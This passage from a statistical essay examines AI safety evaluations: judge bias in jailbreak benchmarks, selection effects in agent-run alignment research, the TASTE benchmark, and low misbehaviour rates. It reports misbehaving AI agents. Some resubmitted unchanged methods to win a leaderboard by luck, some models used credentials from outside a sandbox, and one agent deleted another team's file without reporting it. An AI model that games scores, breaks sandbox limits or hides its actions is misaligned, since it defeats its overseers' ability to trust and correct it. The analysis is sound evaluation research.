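They also suggest that anyone who proposes a new attack or defence should check the judge by hand, for example on 100 answers. This would reveal a badly broken judge, but it might miss a bias like the one here. If people checked 100 safe answers from each model and found false alarm rates of 12% and 5%, the difference would fall just short of statistical significance.

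Guan and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the human scores, because nobody could have found the discrepancy without those scores. Beyer and colleagues also name the Deliberative Alignment paper as one of the few that report uncertainty and measure safety and over-refusal together.

### Judges that disagree

To find out how common such biases are, Beyer and colleagues ran ten attacks on 25 models and used two popular judges to score the same 5,269,564 answers. One judge comes from StrongREJECT and the other from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. StrongREJECT's judge uses a stricter definition of a successful attack, so its attack success rates are lower.

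The gap between judges depended on what was being judged, with disagreements of up to 24 points across models and 25 points for particular attacks. It varied considerably even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. This variation matters because a constant gap would shift every model by the same amount and do little harm.

Two judges can rank models differently if their scores differ more for one model than for another. Suppose one judge gives models A and B attack success rates of 50% and 55%, and a second judge's rates are 5 points lower for A and 24 points lower for B, at 45% and 31%. Switching to the second judge then makes B look safer instead of A. Beyer and colleagues had no human labels for the answers their judges scored, so they couldn't say which judge was more accurate. But when two judges disagree about an answer, at least one of them must be wrong.

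Judges respond to how an answer is written as well as to its content. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise a judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful answers it labels safe, by up to 0.24. A training method that changes a model's style could therefore appear to change its safety. When the researchers altered the answers to fool the judges, some judges labelled every harmful answer safe.

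*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested panels of judges on pairs of answers. The best panel was much less sensitive to superficial features than single judges were, but apologies and the order of the two answers still affected its choices. Many refusals open with an apology, so sensitivity to apologies could easily affect a comparison of safety methods.

Judges also tend to apply their own idea of what is safe. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed a verdict when the context or the stated definition of safety conflicted with their prior view. This matters when a table compares models from different companies, because policies differ and a judge may mark an answer as unsafe that the model's developer deliberately allows. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend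 testing only on requests that nearly all developers consider harmful.

A judge can also be used in training. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* uses Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, to select its training examples and, in one version of the method, to provide the safety reward during reinforcement learning. If the same classifier then scored the final test, a good result would partly reflect how well the model had learned to write answers that Llama Guard labels safe. Results from a judge not used in training are stronger evidence.

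### Small choices in the test set-up

Attack success rates depend on technical details that papers often leave out. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same 100 harmful prompts, and changed small parts of the set-up.

| Change from the reference set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Message format from a popular software library | 85% |
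| Less strict filter for invalid inputs | 78% |
| More types of characters allowed | 73% |
| Model weights stored at lower precision | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The system message contains the developer's general instructions to the model. Among the five set-ups that include one, the attack success rate ranges from 71% to 85%. Any of these set-ups could appear in a careful paper, and a new defence that lowered the rate by the same 14 points would normally be considered effective.

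But some of that spread may be due to chance. With 100 prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 4 points. If all five set-ups were equally effective and their results were independent, the highest and lowest rates would differ by about 10 points on average. The set-ups shared the same prompts, so chance probably accounts for less than that, but the experiment is too small to show how much each choice matters.

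Two other effects are far too large to be due to chance. Leaving out the system message lowered the success rate by 30 points. In a separate test on an older Llama model, an attack succeeded 91% of the time when the code correctly handled one invisible space character, but only 63% of the time when it did not. A researcher who made that mistake while testing a new defence would see a big apparent improvement in safety that had nothing to do with the defence.

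As thezvi points out, people developed the jailbreaks in OpenAI's test against models that lacked deliberative alignment. New attacks aimed at o1's way of reasoning might work better, so a high score against existing attacks is only limited evidence of how well o1 would resist attackers who adapt.

### GuidedBench

*GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) reviewed how 37 jailbreak studies measured success. It found that the studies used different scoring systems and lacked specific criteria for each harmful request. Most relied on keywords, so an answer might count as a refusal because it contained the word "cannot".

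Huang and colleagues wrote a checklist for each of 200 harmful requests, listing the information an answer would need to contain to be useful to an attacker. The checklists average 4.3 items. A language model judge checks which items are present, and the score is the share it finds, so the judge no longer has to decide how harmful an answer is overall.

The GuidedBench paper tested ten attack methods on five models. Earlier studies had reported success rates above 90% for some of these methods, but the best one averaged only about 30% on GuidedBench. GuidedBench uses different requests, and it gives an answer that contains half the items on its list a score of 50%, while many older systems would count that answer as a full success. The drop therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of the earlier successes were false. The 30% is also an average over only two models, on which the method scored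 17% and 42%.

The keyword systems did badly on answers that looked like successful attacks but contained little or nothing useful. One of them counted as successes 88% of the answers that merely reworded the request, while the checklist counted 5%. That keyword system also ranked one group of attack methods in almost the reverse order. The systems that used a language model as the judge produced broadly similar rankings, though their success rates differed. A paper's ranking may therefore be sound even when its percentages are not, at least if the paper doesn't rely on keywords.

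To measure agreement, Huang and colleagues had three language models score the same answers and calculated the variance of the three scores. A lower variance means closer agreement.

| Scoring system | Variance | Reduction with GuidedBench's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.0450 | 82.9% |
| HarmBench | 0.0435 | 82.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0429 | 82.1% |
| StrongREJECT, "specific" part only | 0.0321 | 76.0% |
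| StrongREJECT, "convincing" part only | 0.0281 | 72.6% |
| GuidedBench's checklist | 0.0077 | |

The abstract reports a reduction of "at least 76.03%", which doesn't quite match these results. The reduction is at least 82% compared with any complete scoring system, and at least 72.6% if the separate parts of StrongREJECT's score are also counted. The 76.03% figure is correct only for the comparison with the "specific" part.

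Variance also makes the improvement look larger than standard deviation would, because it squares the differences. Compared with StrongREJECT, the standard deviation falls 58%, from 0.21 to 0.09. Part of this drop comes from the finer scale. If one of three judges disagrees about a yes-or-no verdict, its score differs from the others by 1, but if it disagrees about one item on a list of four, its score differs by 0.25 and the variance is one sixteenth as large. The judges could therefore disagree just as often and still have a much lower variance.

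Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since three judges that gave every answer a zero would agree perfectly. Huang and colleagues therefore had two experts label 700 answers. The experts agreed with each other 93.4% of the time, and the three models agreed with them 88.5% to 97.1% of the time. This is good evidence that the checklist works for these requests, but writing a separate checklist for every request takes much more effort than reusing a general judge.

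### Why copied numbers are not comparable

Authors often save time by copying a competitor's score from the original paper. This puts results from two experiments in the same column, so the gap between them reflects differences in the prompts, attacks, software and judges as well as any difference between the models. Claude 3.5 appears in both the STAIR paper and OpenAI's chart, so comparing its scores shows how large this effect can be.

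| Source of the StrongREJECT score | Claude 3.5 | Model compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| STAIR paper | 0.936 | STAIR with beam search, 0.939 |
| OpenAI's chart, as estimated by Beyer and colleagues | 0.789 | o1, 0.875 |
| OpenAI's human check | 0.90 | o1, 0.92 |

Copying the 0.939 and the 0.875 into one table would make an open model with 8 billion parameters appear six points safer than o1, even though STAIR with beam search only matched Claude in the STAIR paper's experiment and Claude scored well below o1 on OpenAI's chart. The STAIR paper averaged the results of two attacks, while OpenAI scored each prompt on the attacks that worked best. The judges and the versions of Claude 3.5 may also have differed.

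Claude's two automated scores are almost 15 points apart, a gap larger than most of the leads in either paper. Readers can see the mismatch only because Claude appears in both experiments. The error can differ from model to model, so subtracting 15 points from every STAIR score wouldn't correct it. For example, the judge on OpenAI's chart underrated Claude by 11 points and o1 by less than 5.

Results on the same dataset may not be comparable if researchers use different parts of it. Beyer and colleagues found papers that tested only 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers chose them. If one group picks the hardest prompts and another removes them, their scores will differ even for the same model.

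The reliable alternative is to rerun every method with the same prompts, attacks and judge. This is expensive, and Beyer and colleagues note that a group that saves money by testing on its own small subset shifts the expense to everyone who later wants to compare results. They propose giving each dataset a small fixed subset for quick experiments and using the full set for a paper's main claims.

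### When a small dataset is enough

Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Testing jailbreaks takes a lot of computing power. One common attack, at its default settings, needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the model) for each prompt. Requiring much larger datasets could therefore shut out university groups and slow research. A small dataset is also enough to reveal an effect if the effect is large enough, and they cite a study that convincingly demonstrated very high attack success with only 50 prompts.

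On OpenAI's challenging refusal test, o1 scored 0.92 and GPT-4o scored 0.713, a gap large enough to be statistically significant with only 27 prompts. The four-point gap between o1 and Claude on XSTest would need about 400 prompts to be significant in an unpaired test. That test would need about 820 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

The cost argument is much weaker for over-refusal, the half of OpenAI's claim that failed the significance test. Testing over-refusal doesn't involve an attack, so the model only has to answer each prompt once. Beyer and colleagues suggest using 1,306 harmless prompts from the public dataset CoCoNot that are similar to those in XSTest. With that many prompts, a lead of about 2.2 points would be significant even without pairing.

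Their other counterarguments are less directly relevant. They cite research in which 100 carefully selected questions gave a good estimate of a model's score on MMLU, which has more than 15,000. But MMLU needs no judge, and a subset that works there may not work for jailbreaks. They also note that image generation advanced quickly even though its standard measures often disagreed with human preferences. That was possible because big improvements show up on almost any measure, but the difference between o1 and Claude is only two points, which is smaller than the bias of the judge that first measured it.

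## Automated alignment research: the best of many methods and a 92-pair test

If researchers try many methods and report the one that scored highest, its score can be too high even with an accurate judge and a large test. This bias, called a selection effect, matters more now that AI agents do research, because they can try hundreds of methods in the time a person needs to try a few. Two Anthropic studies from August 2026 show how to allow for it. One reports the best of about 150 methods for each problem, and the other ranks 19 models on only 92 test items.

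### How the agents searched

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment failures to reduce, such as deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model and posted the result on a leaderboard that all five agents could see.

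The score combines three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half of its 60-point gap to 100%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so a method scores zero if there is even one benchmark it doesn't improve.

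Twenty-eight researchers also proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. Their best scores below include scores from methods that damaged the model's general abilities, even though such methods officially count as zero.

| Alignment failure | Methods the agents tried | Agents' winning score | Human ideas | Best human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | 5 | 0% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 6 | 68% |
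| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | 3 | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | 7 | 10% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 4 | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | none | |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 1 | 23% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | none | |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | none | |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | 4 | 12% |

The counts come from a chart and add up to 1,660, although the text gives a total of 1,601.

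### Why the highest score is too high

Suppose that 100 methods are equally good, each with a true score of 80%, and a researcher tests each one once on 400 prompts. The standard error is 2 points, so most scores fall between 76% and 84%. The highest of the 100 scores is about 85% on average, or 2.5 standard errors above the true score. If an equally good baseline is also tested once, the best of the 100 has a 40% chance of beating it by a margin that is statistically significant in an unpaired test, compared with 2.5% for a single method chosen in advance.

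| Equally good methods tried | Average bias of the highest score, in standard errors | Bias if the standard error is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 44 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 221 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 |

Most of the inflation in a best-of-many score comes from the first few attempts. Even four attempts, the number of rows STAIR had in its own table, can add a full standard error.

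The bias is smaller when some methods really are better than others, because the winner then owes more of its lead to quality. Let σ be the standard error of each score and τ the standard deviation of the methods' true scores. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, the winner's average bias is

bias = k × σ² / √(σ² + τ²),

where k is the number of standard errors in the table above. With 100 methods and a standard error of 2 points, the bias is 5 points if the methods are equally good, 3.5 points if their true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and only 1 point if it is 10 points.

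In Chen and colleagues' charts, the best score so far climbs steadily for every failure. This is weak evidence of progress, since the highest of a growing number of noisy scores tends to climb even if the methods do nothing. The size of the gains is much better evidence. If the methods did nothing, picking the best result could produce a score of 67% on jailbreaks only if the standard error were about 25 points.

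Some agents noticed the effect and exploited it. Chen and colleagues caught 39 cases of cheating, and in 26 of them the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A re-run of an already effective method reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the cheating attempts became a reported result. An honest researcher who tries 26 small variations that make no difference has the same chance of a lucky score as an agent that resubmits one method 26 times.

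### What the held-out tests establish

A held-out test removes the selection effect because luck on the first test does not carry over to new prompts. In the example with 100 equal methods, the winner that scored 85% would average 80% on 400 new prompts. But the researcher has to choose the winner before the new test and run that test only once. Testing five equally good finalists and reporting the highest score would bring back a bias of about 1.2 standard errors.

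Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. For each of the ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If the training had made no difference, this would happen about once in 1,000 times. Nobody had used the hidden benchmarks to choose the methods, so selection can't explain the result.

For their further tests, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods from each leaderboard and chose the one with the highest score on the hidden benchmark. Because that benchmark had helped to pick the winner, it was no longer a clean test of it. They acknowledge this and treat Petri, an automated audit, as the real test. In Petri, one AI model tries to draw bad behaviour out of another over a conversation of one, three or five turns. They did not use Petri to choose the methods, and the chosen methods did better on it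 than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This test reused the hidden benchmark, so a method that happened to suit those questions might keep some of its advantage. Luck in the original training run would not carry over, because the larger models needed new runs.

These tests show that the agents found methods that reduce the failures, but not how much of an 82% or a 26% is luck, because the hidden benchmark and Petri measure different things from the benchmarks the agents were optimising. A smaller gain on the hidden benchmark or Petri could mean that the first score was lucky or that the method generalises poorly. To tell which, the researchers would have to test the winning method again on new questions from the original benchmarks.

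The claim that the methods preserve general capability is less well supported. A method failed the check only if the trained model's 95% interval on a test of general ability lay entirely below the untrained model's. With intervals of equal length, failing requires a drop about 1.4 times as large as the usual threshold for significance, so the check would detect a large loss but could miss a moderate one. In the web version, Chen and colleagues write "largely preserving general capability", which fits the evidence better.

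In a separate experiment, an agent built on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 sets of training data, and training on the best one closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The agent was optimising against a Petri audit, so Petri was no longer a held-out test, and the 65% is the highest score from the search. The true gap between the agent's best model and the released one is therefore probably a little more than seven points. The result is still striking for about 2,400 training examples, but it covers only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix.

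### Agents against 28 researchers

The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on, but the agents had many more attempts. The human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas in total. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents had between 44 and 221 scored attempts on each of these failures and could learn from every one.

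The scoring rule made this inequality worse. A method that closes 60% of the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth scores zero overall. If it closed 5% on the fourth, it would score 32%. An agent that saw the zero could improve its method on the weak benchmark and try again, but a researcher could not. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, and some of them may have needed only a small change.

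Choosing the best of many methods probably explains little of the largest leads. On jailbreaks, the agents led by 57 points after 152 attempts, and luck alone would produce that lead only if the standard error were more than 20 points. The 14-point leads on deception and sycophancy are less certain, since a standard error of about 5 points would be enough to produce them if the methods were equally good.

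A smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that repeated searches can differ by several percentage points. For sycophancy, they removed parts of the agents' set-up one at a time. The score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% without the shared forum, and from 29.4% to 20.7% without the literature review. The complete set-up scored 23.3% in one comparison and 29.4% in the other, a difference about as large as the supposed effect of the forum. Each condition was a single run, and they call the results only suggestive.

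The time the agents needed is more informative about the quality of individual ideas. On average, they took 6.4 hours (95% interval 1.9 to 10.9) to beat the best human idea. On jailbreaks, they took 14.5 hours to beat an idea that had closed only 10% of the gap. People's first attempts were therefore often better than the agents' early ones, and the agents won by continuing to try.

Giving agents more attempts than people may be a reasonable way to spend a research budget. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the GPUs, while one researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200. But a test of whether agents have better ideas than people would need to give both the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

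Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison, and that taking the best of about 150 scores biases the agents' result upwards. They conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. The abstract leaves out these qualifications and says only that the human methods underperformed.

In another comparison, with equal attempts, 30 searches started from a human idea and 30 let the agents choose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. This is evidence against a large benefit from human direction, but each group had only one to seven searches for each failure, so a modest benefit or harm could easily have gone unnoticed.

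In another benchmark, selection favors the human baseline. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently a researcher uses computing power when designing experiments. It has eight tasks, each attempted by at least two of 24 experts. The baseline is the best expert attempt on each task, so luck tends to raise it. Claude Opus 5.5 was still 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But it was the best of 20 models, so its score may be somewhat high too.

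### Unequal tuning

Selection also affects ordinary papers that report only one new method. Authors usually adjust their method's settings, such as the learning rate or the wording of a prompt, until it works well, but they may run each baseline only once, with its default settings. The table shows one row per method, so readers can't tell that one row is the best of, say, 50 attempts.

This gives the new method two advantages. One is luck, as in the example with 100 equal methods. The other is that some settings really are better, and only the new method was tuned to find them. A held-out test removes the luck but not the advantage from unequal effort.

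Suppose a new method and its baseline are equally good. For both, the true score varies across settings with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. If researchers try 50 settings for the new method and one for the baseline, the new method will lead by 6.4 points on average. Half of that lead is measurement noise and disappears on a held-out test. The other 3.2 points remain, but the baseline would have gained as much from the same tuning.

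The remedy is to give every method the same tuning budget, choose the settings on one set of data and report scores on another. An equal number of tuning attempts may not be the fairest budget if one method has many more settings or costs much more to run, but authors can at least report how many attempts each method had. Without that number, a small lead over an untuned baseline is weak evidence of which method is better.

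### Correcting for many comparisons

Running many significance tests creates a similar problem. When no real differences exist, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result, and 20 tests have a 64% chance.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With three tests, each p-value must be below 1.67%. The Holm correction gives the same protection but finds more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/3, the next with 5%/2 and the largest with 5%, and stops at the first failure. With p-values of 1%, 2% and 4%, only the 1% result passes Bonferroni, but all three pass Holm.

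Both corrections limit the chance of even one false positive, which can be too strict for a search through hundreds of methods. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It suits a first screening, where a later test will catch the false positives.

Authors have to count every comparison that could have produced the headline result, including those they left out of the paper, whichever correction they use. A claim that requires every test to succeed, such as OpenAI's claim that o1 was better on two measures at once, needs no correction.

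### TASTE and the best of 19 models

Most research ideas have no benchmark that can score them automatically, so someone has to judge which are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can judge AI safety ideas. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals and had ten safety researchers rate them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

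The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher rated both proposals at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about both ratings. A model gets a pair right if it predicts which proposal that researcher preferred. Its answer is an average over both orders of the proposals and two versions of the prompt.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. The standard error of a 60% score on 92 pairs is √(0.6 × 0.4/92), or 5.1 percentage points. Guessing would score 50% on average. Exact coin-toss calculations give these thresholds.

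| Right out of 92 | Score | Conclusion at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 61 or more | 66.3% or more | Above chance, even as one of 19 models |
| 56 to 60 | 60.9% to 65.2% | Above chance, if it was the only model tested |
| 37 to 55 | 40.2% to 59.8% | Unresolved |
| 32 to 36 | 34.8% to 39.1% | Below chance, if it was the only model tested |
| 31 or fewer | 33.7% or less | Below chance, even as one of 19 models |

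Fable 5's 60% means 55 right answers, or 55.5 if one pair earned the half credit that the benchmark gives for a probability of exactly 0.5. With 55, the two-sided p-value is about 0.08. Baig and colleagues describe the model as "narrowly above chance", which would be correct for a one-sided test that ignores the possibility of scoring below chance. Fable 5 refused some questions, and Baig and colleagues substituted its answers to related questions or, failing that, another model's answers. These substitutions affected 9 of 184 combinations of pair and prompt and could easily have moved the score by one pair in either direction.

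Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. If 19 models guessed independently, there would be a 52% chance that at least one got 55 or more right. On average, the highest score would be about 60% and the lowest about 40%. The actual scores ranged from 41% to 60%, with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 5.1 points, compared with 5.2 points for guessing. These results give almost no reason to rank one model above another.

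Some other results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort, and from 46% to 58% when it rated one proposal at a time. But both comparisons use the same 92 pairs. The first rise is a net gain of 11 pairs, which is significant only if the model's answers at the two effort levels differed on 25 pairs or fewer.

A different model, Kimi K3, got the highest score in the paper's tests of different prompts, reaching 66% when it saw the researchers' scoring guide and examples of their earlier ratings. That would pass the corrected threshold for 19 models, but Baig and colleagues tested four such prompts, which makes 76 combinations of model and prompt and raises the threshold to 63 right answers, or 68.5%. They also found that models given examples often relied on simple clues, such as which techniques a particular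 researcher liked. One researcher's preferences determine 38 of the 92 correct answers, so a model could raise its score a lot by learning what that person tends to prefer.

### Below chance, and below people

In November 2026, Sarah Wang published a rerun of the benchmark, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Any score under 50% is literally below chance, but about half of all guessers would score that low. Evidence that Astra's judgement is worse than guessing would require a score of 36 or fewer out of 92 (39.1%). If Astra was singled out only because it scored lowest of the three models, the corrected limit is 34 (37.0%). A score between that limit and 50% supports only the weaker conclusion that the rerun found no sign of good judgement.

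A score reliably below chance would be strange, because it would mean the model had detected something the researchers cared about but chose the opposite. Reversing its answers would then give a useful judge. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro's 41% in the original study, the lowest of the 19 scores, is compatible with guessing.

Baig and colleagues estimate that people would score 77% on the benchmark. They checked each preferred proposal against ratings from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the answer. For most pairs, no other researcher had rated both proposals, so they combined one person's rating of one proposal with another person's rating of the other. After dropping ties, they had 85 pairs and an agreement rate of 77.4%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 67% to 85%.

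People outscore Fable 5 by 17.6 points. If the scores are independent, that lead has a standard error of 6.8 points and is statistically significant. But the lead is less certain than this calculation suggests, because the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals. Four of those proposals appear in ten pairs each, so an unusual rating of one of them could affect ten answers. On the 52 pairs without those four proposals, people score about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, and 52 pairs are too few to tell whether an eight-point gap is real.

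The human score also depends on which pairs are kept. One proposal appeared in 40 of 166 pairs before Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances. When they randomly varied which surplus pairs to drop, the score ranged from 70% to 82%. They also checked their filters for confidence and rating gaps on the same ratings that produced the human score, which may have made it slightly too high, but they think combining ratings from different people makes it slightly too low.

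More pairs would reduce the standard error but not the disagreement among the people who set the answers. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the other researchers' ratings favoured the proposal that the benchmark counts as worse. The researchers spent 150 minutes on each group of 15 proposals, or about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that this was too little time, and that the models had too little opportunity to think or search the web. Longer reviews might produce more consistent answers. If they did, about 190 independent pairs would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a model that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses.

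## Low rates of misbehaviour in a system card and a public tracker

Tests of rare misbehaviour can need far more items than a test like TASTE. Comparing two models that misbehave only a few percent of the time can take thousands of trials, because nearly all the information comes from the rare failures.

### Three rates from one sandbox test

In November 2026 Anthropic tested its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running an AI agent) and counted the scenarios in which the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the rates as 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

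A table would put the 3.1% in bold. To see what it would take to justify that, suppose the true rates are p₁ and p₂. For an 80% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level, each model needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80%.

| True rates | Trials needed per model | Failures to expect from the two models |
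|---|---|---|
| 3.1% and 39% | 17 | 0.5 and 7 |
| 3.1% and 6.2% | 720 | 22 and 45 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 3.1% and 3.3% | 122,000 | 3,770 and 4,010 |

Detecting a doubling takes about the same number of failures at 0.1% as at 3.1%, but at 0.1% it takes more than 30 times as many trials to collect them. The formula is rough when it predicts less than one failure, as it does for 3.1% against 39%. An exact test for that comparison would need a few more trials than 17.

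The percentages put a lower limit on the size of Anthropic's test. If both models went through the same scenarios once each, there must have been at least 359 scenarios to produce rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, with 11 failures for Mythos 5.2 and 12 for Opus 5.5. At that size, the models would differ by one failure, and the 95% interval for the gap would run from 2.8 points in favour of Mythos 5.2 to 2.4 points in favour of Opus 5.5. Either model could plausibly misbehave about twice as often as the other.

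Even with paired scenarios, a gap of 0.2 points could be significant only if the test had at least about 3,000 scenarios, because significance requires a difference of at least six. In its system card for Opus 5.5 (the report on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes at release), Anthropic calls a slightly lower election integrity score "within the margin of error". The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% would also be within the margin of error on any test of ordinary size.

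Sampling error is unlikely to explain the improvement on Mythos 5. Even with 359 scenarios, the drop from 39% would have a 95% interval of about 31 to 41 points.

A low rate of misbehaviour is harder to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) had already listed as a limitation that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

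### What zero failures rule out

A model that never fails in a test may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar tasks. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean trials. The 3/n bound is a little lower than the upper end of the Wilson interval, roughly 3.84/n, because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

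One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. A developer who planned 3,000 trials to show a rate below one in 1,000, and then saw one failure, would need about 4,700 trials in total with no further failures. If the developer stopped at 3,000 and called the failure an isolated case, the results would not support the claim.

The approximation is too pessimistic for very small tests. For five clean runs it gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%. Even with the exact bound, five clean runs of a scenario are weak evidence of how the model would behave in the next five.

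### Many runs of few scenarios

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, which is a poor assumption when a test repeats each scenario several times. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a benchmark that repeats scenarios in this way to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each of the 20 models gets one score, the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

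According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios come from 11 environments and the test repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

| Model | Cheating rate ↓ |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
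| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Astra's score of 0.8% is an average of its cheating rates across 25 scenarios. Faisal writes that Astra gamed the system in 0.8% of scenarios, but that would be 0.2 of the 25 scenarios, and the count must be a whole number. The same average could come from Astra cheating very occasionally in many scenarios, or 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24.

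There were also more than 25 × 5 = 125 runs. With exactly 125, every score would be a multiple of 0.8%, and neither 1.1% nor 4.1% is. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios have several variants.

Suppose, then, that each scenario has 25 runs, which makes 625 in total, and that a model cheats five times. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of √(0.008 × 0.992/625), or 0.36 points, wherever the five cheats occurred. A clustered standard error treats the scenario as the unit, because runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. If r₁ to r₂₅ are the cheating rates in the 25 scenarios and r is their average, it is

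clustered standard error = √(Σ(rᵢ − r)² / (25 × 24)).

| Where the five cheats occurred (constructed) | Average | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of five scenarios | 0.8% | 0.36 points | 0.33 points |
| All five in one scenario | 0.8% | 0.36 points | 0.80 points |

When all the cheating occurs in one scenario, the clustered standard error equals the average, however many runs there are. The 625 runs then give about as much precision as 124 independent runs.

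More runs per scenario help less and less. If ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, S scenarios with m runs each are worth

S × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 25 scenarios and a correlation of 0.2, five runs each are worth 69 independent runs and 100 runs each are worth only 120. Testing 50 scenarios five times each would be worth 139, at a tenth of the cost of those 2,500 runs.

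The ordinary way of counting runs is appropriate for someone who cares only about these 25 scenarios. They need to know how much the result would change if the same scenarios ran again, and variation between scenarios is irrelevant to that. But people read a public ranking as a guide to how agents behave on tasks in general, and for that purpose the scenarios are a sample of 25.

Clustering weakens the 3/n bound in the same way. If a model never cheated in 625 independent runs, its true rate would be below about 0.5%. If all runs of a scenario turn out alike, the 625 runs give only 25 independent results, and the model might still cheat in up to 11% of scenarios of this kind.

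### Which places in the ranking are secure

The scores alone give an upper limit on the clustered standard error. For a given average p, the standard error is largest when the cheating is concentrated in as few scenarios as possible. The limit is about √(p(1 − p)/24) when p is 4% or more, and p when it is lower. That gives 0.8 points for Astra, 4.0 for Opus 5.5 and about 10 for each of the two models at the bottom.

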